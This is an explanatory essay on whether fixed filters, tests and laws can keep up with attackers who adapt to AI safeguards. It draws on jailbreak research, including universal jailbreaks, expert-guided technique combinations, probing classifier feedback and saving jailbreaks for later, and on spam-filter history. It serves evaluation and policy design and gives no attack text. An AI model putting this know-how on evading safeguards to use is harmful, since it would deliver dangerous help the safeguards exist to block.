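# Can static rules keep pace with adversaries who adapt to AI safeguards?

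## What are static rules, adaptive defences and the adversaries they face?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that stops an AI model from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. Developers need safeguards because much of what makes a model useful to a chemist or a network administrator also makes it useful to someone who means harm. People who want the forbidden help look for ways past the safeguards, developers close the ones they hear about, and people look for new ones. Spam filters, antivirus software and bank fraud controls have gone through a similar cycle for much longer.

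Governments have begun to write AI safety duties into law, and a law usually keeps its wording for years. Whether it still works against adversaries who change their methods depends on what it holds fixed.

### Layers of safeguards

Developers of the most capable models combine several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers are smaller automated systems that can block a request before the model answers or an answer before the user sees it. In account monitoring, staff or software look for patterns of misuse, often after the event, and close the accounts behind them. All three appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a government body's review of two years of testing, together with bounty programmes that help developers hear about attacks already spreading online.

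None of these layers is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, rates content filters as very effective against misuse but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get through. Monitoring lets a developer cut off malicious users, but some misuse is hard to detect, and enforcement can hinder well-meant safety research. Developers therefore practise "defence in depth", which means combining independent layers so that if one fails, another still works. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concluded that current techniques are all flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection.

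A classifier can let a dangerous request through or stop a harmless one, which is a false positive. The developer chooses the balance between these errors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so the requests an attacker can get slightly past the classifiers are not very dangerous anyway. The classifiers also stop some of programmers' routine work. False positives matter for law too, because a developer could satisfy a rule about failed attacks by blocking nearly everything.

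### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Most are unusual ways of presenting a request. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one request, or one very specific kind of request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic points out in a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks that many harmful projects have several steps, and a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

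Testers differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Anthropic gives no percentage and describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. It ranks narrow harmful jailbreaks below universal ones, and minor jailbreaks, which reach little beyond the safety margin, below those. The UK AI Security Institute also considers the quality of the answers, which should be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

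A report that somebody has jailbroken a model can mean very different things. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

No known safeguard stops every jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its report covers models released up to October 2025. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June 2026, but Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It also says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

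### What can stay fixed

A static rule is a filter, test or legal requirement that stays the same until someone formally changes it. *Rule Design*, a book chapter on how regulators frame their demands, describes rules as inherently static generalisations that regulators can modify as circumstances change. An adaptive defence is one that its operators routinely change in response to attacks they have seen or expect, without a formal decision each time.

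Adapting a defence can mean loosening it as well as tightening it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched the model with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. Much of the rewriting exempted harmless uses.

Some developers give up this option by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run a copy on their own machines, cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the developer can no longer patch the weaknesses that people find.

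Discussions of "fixed rules" often conflate the filter, the test and the law, any of which can stay the same while the others change. A static filter could be a list of banned words or a classifier that nobody retrains.

A static test is less obvious and causes more trouble. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they mostly built new attacks on the same underlying mechanisms. A safeguard could therefore score better every year on an old list of prompts and remain vulnerable to close variants of them. FAR.AI's team tried to avoid this by breaking jailbreaks down into 67 component techniques, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They also labelled their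 standard "Version 1.0" and promised revisions.

A law can also require the filter or the test. Most law is static in the sense used here, but a law can stay fixed while the defence it requires changes, as two invented clauses show.

The first clause is "Block messages containing these words", followed by a list. An attacker who reads the list knows which words to avoid. The clause sets only a minimum, so the developer may add words but doesn't have to. Until the law changes, the developer must also keep blocking the listed words, even after attackers have stopped using them and only harmless people still do.

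The second clause is "Keep successful attacks below this rate", where the rate might be one in a hundred. A developer whose filter stopped 99.5% of attacks in January but only 90% in June would be in breach by June, however sophisticated the filter, and would have to improve it to comply again. The wording could stay the same for twenty years while developers keep changing their defences to meet it.

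Someone must still decide which attacks count towards the rate. Suppose an annex to the law lists 500 attacks from the year of enactment. The developer can train its filter on those 500 and keep passing indefinitely, while real attackers use others. The second clause then works much like the first, except that the frozen part is in the annex, where fewer people will notice it. If testers assemble new attacks each time, the rate remains meaningful, but the result depends on how good the testers are and how long they have.

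### Four forms of legal duty

Writers on regulation have dozens of names for ways of framing a duty and use them inconsistently. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from an American study of safety rules in hazardous industries, notes that professionals call two quite different kinds of rule "performance-based". The committee behind it coined its own terms to avoid the confusion. This section uses the more familiar names, each with a single meaning.

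A prescriptive requirement is a legal duty to use a named method or technical measure. One of the National Academies' examples is installing a particular type of valve. A performance-based requirement is a legal duty to reach a stated result by any method, such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions under a limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-based regulation* similarly defines the approach by measurable outcomes rather than set techniques and procedures.

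A management-based requirement is a legal duty to have, follow and document a process for handling risk. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe this approach as directing firms to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility over how to reach them. They draw on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

A continuously updated standard is a technical standard that a legal duty refers to and that a named body revises on a schedule or after incidents. For example, a Nevada statute, in the copy published by FindLaw, requires businesses that take payment cards to comply with "the current version" of the card industry's data security standard. When the industry's council issues a new version, the duty changes without an amendment to the statute. Federal agencies in the United States cannot do this when they incorporate an outside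 publication into their rules by reference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the approval covers only one edition and excludes future revisions, so the older edition remains the law until the rule is changed.

A standard of this type can itself contain named methods, target results or processes. What marks it out is who may rewrite the duty, and how often. Applied to AI safeguards, the four forms might look like this:

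| Legal form | Invented clause | What can change while the law's text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "Block messages containing these words" | Only what the developer adds voluntarily |
| Performance-based | "Keep successful attacks below this rate" | The filter; also the test, unless the law fixes the list of attacks |
| Management-based | "Review misuse every quarter, act on the findings and keep records" | The filter and the developer's own tests |
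| Continuously updated standard | "Comply with the current version of the safeguard standard" | Whatever the standard covers, each time its keeper revises it |

The National Academies' scheme also includes general duties, such as the American requirement that employers keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. These duties require people to avoid a harm without prescribing how, and they rely on penalties or liability when the harm occurs. The arguments for and against each form depend a good deal on how quickly attackers adapt, which varies from one attacker to another.

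### Who the adversaries are

States and organised criminals are the best-resourced adversaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recorded hostile groups in late 2025 using AI to research targets, deceive victims and write malware faster, and by May 2026 GTIG was describing use on an industrial scale. Timm and colleagues cite cases of terrorist groups using AI models in their daily operations and lone individuals using them to plan shootings and bombings.

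Hobbyists are a separate group. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 13.4% of surveyed chatbot users had tried a jailbreak for entertainment, 14.2% to explore what the system could do and 13.2% to get specific information. Some gave more than one reason. Researchers also attack safeguards, often at the developer's invitation. They help developers fix a flaw faster when they report it privately, but may help other attackers if they publish it first.

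How fast any of these people adapt depends first on what they learn from a failed attempt. A chatbot replies within seconds. Fable 5 notifies users when a classifier has blocked a request, which is fair to honest customers but also gives dishonest ones useful information. An adaptive attacker studies such responses and revises the attack. Timm and colleagues left automated methods of this sort out of their first standard because, though powerful, they are often more complex and expensive, so passing that standard is weak evidence of how a model would fare against them. Attackers also learn from one another. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks through online communities, traced 42.9% of first sightings to the chat platform Discord, where real-time channels help users revise attacks quickly. However, attacks from Discord worked only 2.8% of the time.

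An adversary's budget includes skill and time as well as money. On xAI's Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and 385 among 500 expert-guided combinations. The experts' advantage was knowing which existing techniques to combine. Defenders can increase the skill, time or money an attack requires. Mrinank Sharma, speaking as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, conceded that no system is perfect but argued that requiring enough effort deters a lot of people.

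What deterred attackers do next depends on their aims. A hobbyist may be satisfied with a minor jailbreak that produces any forbidden answer. Someone with a practical goal who doesn't need a particular model can switch to a less well-defended one. This is a form of displacement, in which attackers move to another target or method when one is closed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of the four models and at more than $14,000, if one existed at all, for the two strongest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile users may already switch between models at different stages of an operation. A group that needs something only the best-defended model can do can't switch, so it has more reason to keep trying.

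Most users, however, may hardly adapt. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that users' strategies stayed stable while models' toxic output fell. The paper takes this as evidence against the usual view that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. It is good evidence about most users, but complexity is an imperfect guide to danger because simple attacks can succeed. The paper also suggests that novel, highly complex jailbreaks may come only from academic research and could spread rapidly once published. A safeguard that holds against millions of casual users can still fail against a few people who improve their attacks every week, and a few people are enough to cause serious harm when the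 subject is weapons.

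## How can the speed of adaptation be measured?

Researchers can't observe adaptation directly, so they track changes in how long an attack takes, what it costs and how often it works while the defence stays the same. The choice of measure matters because the same safeguard can look strong on one and weak on another.

### Time to bypass

One measure is time to bypass, which is how long attackers of a stated skill and budget need to get past a defence. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. On the first model, they found and applied a publicly known technique in ten minutes, with a 98% success rate. On the second, they spent more than seven hours developing a new universal jailbreak, which had an 89% success rate.

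That forty-fold increase is real progress, but it is a poor predictor of how long future bypasses will take. The Institute's experts spent the ten minutes applying a jailbreak that someone else had invented, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. If the new jailbreak became public, the time to bypass the second model could also fall to minutes, even if the model did not change. The Institute adds that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or useless to a beginner.

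Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's testing, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a single time for the whole model would mean very little. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. Changes in attack time therefore reflect changes in both the safeguards and the testers' methods.

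*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a more informative measure. Each tester produces a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then adjusts the curves for defences that it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend. A curve can distinguish an attacker who gets a few answers every hour from one who gets no answers for seven hours and then gets them all.

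### Success at a stated budget

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a forbidden answer. It means little unless we also know how many attempts the attack was allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, whose reported success rates were 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate drew 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the other drew only one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time.

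The team then tried harmful requests with no jailbreak. They set a fairly well-defended older model to vary its answers widely and drew 50 answers to each request. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

Measured success rates also depend on how accurately a judge, usually an automated one, identifies successful attacks. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured rates are 46% and 60%. A developer that changed only the style of its model's refusals could see a similar shift from one year's test to the next.

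A larger search budget doesn't guarantee a harder test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small open model protected by a classifier. The classifier cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. Another type of attack succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget. If the second test had taken place a year after the first, the classifier would have seemed to become much less effective, even though it hadn't changed.

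Rare failures are even harder to track. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of one common benchmark, that produces no harmful answers. This result is hardly any evidence about whether the true failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, since it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. A safeguard's failure rate could therefore double and a test of this size would probably not reveal it. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, a test needs about 300 prompts with no harmful answers if the failure rate is one in 100, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000.

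### What the attacker spends

A limit of ten tries counts every try equally, although some attacks can use orders of magnitude more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation instead. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. The paper adds up the operations used by the target's answers, any second model that helps the attacker, any search that uses the target's weights, and the judge. It plots the success rate against this running total to get a "risk-compute curve", then finds the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests.

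The study tested ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on a set of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries for each. One kind of attack used ready-made templates, another used a second model to rewrite the prompt, and a third used the target's weights to search for effective text. In one family of models, moving from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters increased the computation needed for the weight-based attack twentyfold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. The template attack's requirement rose only from 8 to 23 trillion, and it still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten queries. Because attackers can choose the template attack, the larger model's practical advantage is closer to threefold.

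Extra safety training had mixed effects on another model. The template attack needed about 16% more compute to succeed. But the weight-based attack, which had never reached 50% success against the original model, reached it against the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations. The compute needed for the template attack on that version varied about fivefold between types of harm and was far lower for cybercrime than for harassment, a difference that would not be visible in a success rate averaged over all types.

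These results come from small models, and none of the attacks targeted a particular defence. Measuring compute also leaves out human skill, since templates take little compute to run partly because people did the thinking beforehand. All the attacks used little compute in absolute terms. The weight-based runs took three to ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, about one to three minutes per request. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to repeat the tests on successive versions of a safeguard, with attackers who had time to study each one.

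Other measures account for an attack's cost more simply. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit for a success that took more queries, but it weighs each query the same whether the attack is cheap or expensive. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost in dollars, which is closer to what an attacker would care about.

### Detection decay and the half-life of a rule

Unlike these measures, detection decay measures change over time. It is the fall, over months, in the share of attacks that an unchanged defence catches. Its half-life is the time that share takes to halve.

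In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data, then tested it on later months without updating it. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Whether that is fast depends on the measure. The share caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, and at that pace it would take more than nine years to halve. But the share missed doubled about every two months. The share caught is probably more useful for ordinary nuisances, while the share missed matters more where a single miss could be a disaster.

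A half-life makes it possible to compare renewal schedules. Suppose a rule's effectiveness halves every h days, and somebody renews it every T days, restoring it fully each time. After t days it retains 2^(−t/h) of its original effectiveness. Averaged over the whole interval, that comes to:

average effectiveness = h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The results for two invented half-lives are:

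| Rule renewed | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 92% | 99% |
| Every 30 days | 72% | 97% |
| Every year | 12% | 72% |
| Every three years | 4% | 42% |

The percentages are relative to the rule's effectiveness when new, so a filter that catches 80% of attacks at first would average about 74% with a 30-day half-life and weekly renewal. Only the ratio of the renewal interval T to the half-life h matters. A legislature that revises a rule every three years does tolerably well if attackers need a year to halve its effect, and very badly if they need a month. Averages also make slow schedules look safer than they are. With a 30-day half-life and yearly renewal, the rule has about a thousandth of its original strength by day 300, and a patient attacker can wait until then.

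Real defences may not decay exponentially, as assumed here. A new technique can make effectiveness drop in a single step. When Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automated attack absent from their data, even a detector retrained every week caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. Decay can also level off, because many casual users never change their methods and an outdated filter still catches them. The 4% in the table would then be much too pessimistic as an average over all attackers, though perhaps not for the dangerous ones.

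It is also easy to get T wrong. T is the time between the legislature's revisions only when the law itself names the method, as a list of banned words does. If the law instead sets a limit on successful attacks, a developer that retrains its classifier weekly has a T of one week. If the law refers to a continuously updated standard that names methods, T is the time between revisions of the standard.

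### Exposure windows and false positives

The exposure window runs from when a bypass comes into use until a working fix is deployed. In conventional software, a fix can exist long before everyone has it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes this "patch gap", during which attackers target devices that don't yet have the patch. The patch helps them by showing where the flaw was.

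A developer that runs its model on its own servers can avoid most of that gap by changing a classifier for everyone at once. Its difficulty comes earlier in the window, because it can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need a quick and safe way to report jailbreaks to developers. A developer usually won't know when attacks began, so it will have to measure the window from the first report, which makes it look shorter than it was. By that measure alone, a company that discouraged reports could appear to fix every jailbreak promptly.

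Any gain on these measures also brings more false positives. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% implied by their separate measurements of each safeguard. A claim that a defence has improved is therefore incomplete without the false positive rates before and after the change.

Counting refusals doesn't capture all the harm a defence does to ordinary users. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. They found that protective instructions to the model made its answers to harmless requests shorter and changed their content, even when it didn't refuse. They therefore recommend judging a defence by both the share of attackers who never succeed and the share of ordinary users' sessions that finish without a block.

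### The ideal comparison

An experimenter could measure how much updating helps by comparing two initially identical copies of a safeguard. Defenders would update one copy in response to the attacks they see and leave the other unchanged. The experimenter would randomly assign attackers to the copies, let them study the responses and revise their methods for months, and record successes, costs and false positives for each copy. The difference in results would measure the value of updating. A third group of attackers, who never see how the defence responds, would show how much of the unchanged copy's decline was due to attackers adapting to it.

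Researchers have hardly ever compared frozen and updated defences against attackers who can respond to them. Piet and colleagues compared a frozen jailbreak detector with one that retrained weekly on its own labels. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the study period, and the retrained one caught 99.7%. But the jailbreaks came from archives, so nobody could respond to either detector, and the team assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector or didn't try to evade it.

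Pfister and colleagues studied live attackers in a randomised version of their game, which they ran in autumn 2024. The 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts and could revise each one after seeing the reply, but the game's defences stayed fixed. The team later used the recorded sessions to estimate what would have happened if the system had closed a session after three flagged attempts. With their combined defence, this cut-off would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the fixed defences. That figure is probably too high, because the players never faced the cut-off and so couldn't try to work around it. The cut-off is also a static rule, even though it responds to what each player does.

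The full experiment would be awkward to run. A developer can't responsibly let real attackers probe a frozen safeguard on weapons information, so the experiment needs a harmless stand-in such as a password, and success at extracting passwords may not carry over to weapons information. Attackers also talk to one another, so a technique discovered on one copy of the safeguard will soon reach people attacking the other.

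### What distorts the measurements

A detection rate can fall even if attackers aren't adapting, because users' habits, topics and software all change for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) separates this ordinary drift from adversarial drift, which depends on the particular classifier in use. Testing a detector on newer samples than those it learned from, as *TESSERACT* (2018) did for malware, shows that performance has fallen but not why. The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data changed partly because attackers were reacting to developers' fixes to their models, not to the detector under test. The detector's decline is therefore better evidence of how quickly jailbreaks fall out of use than of how quickly someone would beat that detector on purpose.

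Successful attacks also tend to go unrecorded because, unlike blocked requests, which are logged, they can look like ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues examined 1,200 suspicious prompts by hand from a collection of chats they had meant to use as harmless examples, and found 54 jailbreaks. They also built a second system that tests whether a suspected jailbreak produces harmful answers to other requests. It could detect three-quarters of the successful harmful attacks that their updated detector had missed. Using two methods that work differently gives a rough idea of what each one misses, but attacks that escape both remain uncounted.

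Some attackers may be saving their strongest jailbreaks for later. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who can use a strong jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every j months, as developers improve their safeguards or other people report it. Its value if it works grows by its original amount every τ months, the time in which model capabilities double. Relative to using it now, the expected value of waiting Δ months is 2^(−Δ/j) × (1 + Δ/τ). The best delay is j/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative.

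The half-life here is the attack's, so it is longer when defenders are slower. The post suggests 4.3 months for τ, based on the evaluation group METR's measurements of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. With that value, a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is worth saving for 13 months. If the half-life is under about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

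The formula assumes a jailbreak can be used only once. An attacker who could use it today and again next year would have no reason to wait, so the argument holds only if using a jailbreak leads to its discovery. The post also offers no observed case of hoarding, only an analogy with attackers stockpiling unknown software flaws. But if some groups do hoard jailbreaks, both tests and incident records will make safeguards look stronger than they are. The error should be largest for defences that developers rarely update, because a saved jailbreak stays useful against them longest.

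Tests by researchers may overstate or understate how fast real attackers adapt. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, argues that criminals who attack the internet at large avoid developing a new attack until the expected gain justifies the effort. They do best by replacing their tools slowly and picking easy targets. Tests by professionals, whose job is to find new attacks, will therefore overstate how fast these criminals adapt. But testers stop when their contract ends, while a well-funded group with a specific goal can carry on for months.

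## How did spammers respond to fixed filters and to anti-spam law?

Spam filtering is one of the few fields where researchers can test an old defence against later attacks. Archives hold millions of spam messages going back to 1998, and old versions of the filters can still be run. The messages also came from real attackers with something to sell rather than from hired testers.

### From written rules to learned filters

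Early filters used rules that people wrote by hand. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, has hundreds of them. One detects misspellings of "Viagra", another subject lines in capitals. Each rule a message matches adds to its score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually five points.

A learned filter derives its scores from examples. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, uses those counts to give the word a weight, and scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. Microsoft trained its first such filter on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, then used it unchanged for months. Spam changed little at the time, so words like "free" and "money" continued to identify it. Once these filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. By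 2007 Microsoft was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message so it could keep retraining its filter.

Spammers dropped tricks that filters caught easily and kept the ones that worked. In 2003, they disguised words in 5% of the spam sent to Microsoft's Hotmail service by encoding letters in an unusual way. Filters could spot this easily, and by 2004 spammers had stopped doing it. A second trick, breaking words up with invisible code, had many more variants, and the share of spam using this trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

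### Which techniques died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb made the first long study of this kind of turnover in 2006. They ran three years of archived spam, about 39,000 messages a month, through one version of SpamAssassin and followed 495 of its tests. Irwin and Friedman's later replication, *Spam Construction Trends*, reports the totals. Pu and Webb classed 236 of the techniques (48%) as extinct, meaning that their use had fallen to zero or nearly so. Another 64 (13%) co-existed with the filter, meaning that spammers kept using them although it could detect them. The remaining 195 fluctuated too much to fit either class. The use of web-page code to hide words declined, but spammers kept putting illegal characters in the subject line.

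Those percentages are rough. Pu and Webb never published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own for a separate collection of 169,274 messages. They classed 51% of techniques as extinct and 31% as co-existing, but their definition of extinction also included techniques that had been absent for nearly the whole period.

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010) is a better test of fixed filters. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues froze six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 and ran them on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For every release except the newest, the rules it had introduced matched fewer features of spam after its release date. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. These percentages compare the release with the other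 five and don't measure how much spam it caught, so they don't give a half-life for the filter.

Some techniques became much less common after a rule against them appeared. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%.

Guerra and colleagues take the general decline as a sign that spammers notice detection and change tactics. That is probably true, but their data would show a decline even if spammers had not reacted. SpamAssassin's developers wrote each release against the spam they had just seen, and nearly every release performed best on spam from the year before it came out. If a technique is at its peak when developers write a rule against it, it will tend to decline even without the rule. The web-page trick began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's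 rule arrived in June 2004, so other filters may have caused its decline.

Much of the old spam never went away. The team sorted the messages into groups by which releases caught them. In the largest group, 41% of the total, the 2002 release still caught 57% and the 2009 release 97%. These were mostly blunt advertisements, perhaps from people using old mailing software. A second group made up 36% of the total. The releases from 2002 to 2004 caught between 2% and 7% of it, and the last two caught nearly all of it. By 2010 this second group was almost half of all spam, so a filter frozen in 2004 would have been close to useless against the most common kind. (The researchers had to switch off SpamAssassin's blacklists, which would have helped, and they tested no legitimate mail, so false positives are unknown.)

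Updating filters also had a drawback, because each new release dropped old rules as well as adding new ones. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release caught best was rising again. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had returned to tactics the newest release handled less well. They suggest running old and new filters together, though combining filters usually blocks more legitimate mail too.

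### Predicting the spammer's next move

A filter could also try to work out the next trick in advance. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat filtering as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something, such as effort or a less persuasive advertisement. Suppose a message scores g points above the spam threshold, and change i would lower the score by sᵢ at a cost of wᵢ. The spammer looks for the set of changes with

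lowest total of wᵢ, such that the total of sᵢ is at least g

and makes them only if that total is less than the gain from getting the message through.

In an invented example, a message scores 6 points above a filter's spam threshold. Removing the word "free" lowers the score by 4 and costs the spammer 2. Adding a chatty greeting lowers it by 3 and costs 1. Replacing the whole sales pitch lowers it by 6 and costs 5. The first two changes together get the message past the filter at the lowest cost, 3. The spammer makes them if delivery is worth 4, but if it is worth only 2, the spammer leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it.

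The filter can do the same calculation. When an innocent-looking message arrives, it works out which spam messages a sensible spammer would have turned into this one, and raises its estimate that the message is spam accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues report that this filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one in experiments on spam. However, they assume that both sides know each other's costs, and that the spammer doesn't realise the filter is built to anticipate these changes. They also concentrate on a single move by each side. A spammer who discovers the new filter can adapt again, so the method puts the defender only one step ahead.

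Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how hard it is for a spammer who starts with much less knowledge to evade a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages from before May 2004, then counted how many harmless words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Some of their simulated attackers could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked.

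| Attacker's method | Words needed, naive Bayes filter (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy filter (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than the other filter, but it was much easier to beat by probing because it put heavy weight on a few words. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on past spam would have picked the more fragile one. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

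Retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. The quick search cut the amount of spam the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63%, and the other filter's by more than 99%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists, and Lowd and Meek say they are assuming, and hoping, that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The filters also wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, some of it mislabelled by users, and were easier to evade when set to block only 5% of legitimate mail.

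Spammers adapted to some anti-spam techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on years of stored Hotmail data.

### Facebook's response cycle

By 2011 Facebook had built its defences around that problem. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that made 25 billion checks a day and could add new rules and retrained classifiers without restarting. The paper divides an attack into four phases: the attack runs undetected, the system detects it and prepares a response, the response works, and the attackers notice and change their method. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, together called the exposure window, and lengthen the other two.

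Facebook stretched them partly by hiding its response. A suspected phisher, someone trying to steal passwords, could still see his own messages on the site, but his victims could not. To shorten the first two phases, Facebook accepted less accurate classifiers that it could deploy sooner. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

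They also preferred to detect things that attackers find hard to change. Nick Feamster had made a similar case in a 2006 Georgia Tech announcement, arguing that spammers can rewrite a message more easily than anyone can build a filter, but have more trouble changing how it travels across the network. Ramachandran and Feamster had studied more than ten million spam messages, collected over 18 months, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*. Attackers can still change some of these things, though. Facebook's early phishing classifiers relied heavily on where people logged in from, and attackers responded by routing their logins through other people's infected computers. At least one supplier rented such machines to spammers for about $3 a month each.

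The Facebook paper gives little evidence that speed works. It follows one phishing attack, which the system detected in the attack's eighth hour and then reduced as owners got their accounts back. Facebook's engineers could withhold a response from a small group of users and compare them with everyone else, but the paper gives no results from such comparisons.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

Meanwhile, the United States passed its main anti-spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which took effect in January 2004. It prohibits false sender information and deceptive subject lines in commercial email. Senders must identify advertisements as such, give a postal address, offer a working way to opt out, and honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act doesn't require prior consent, so a business may email strangers until they object. Most of these rules prescribe specific conduct, and the core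 duties have changed little since 2004.

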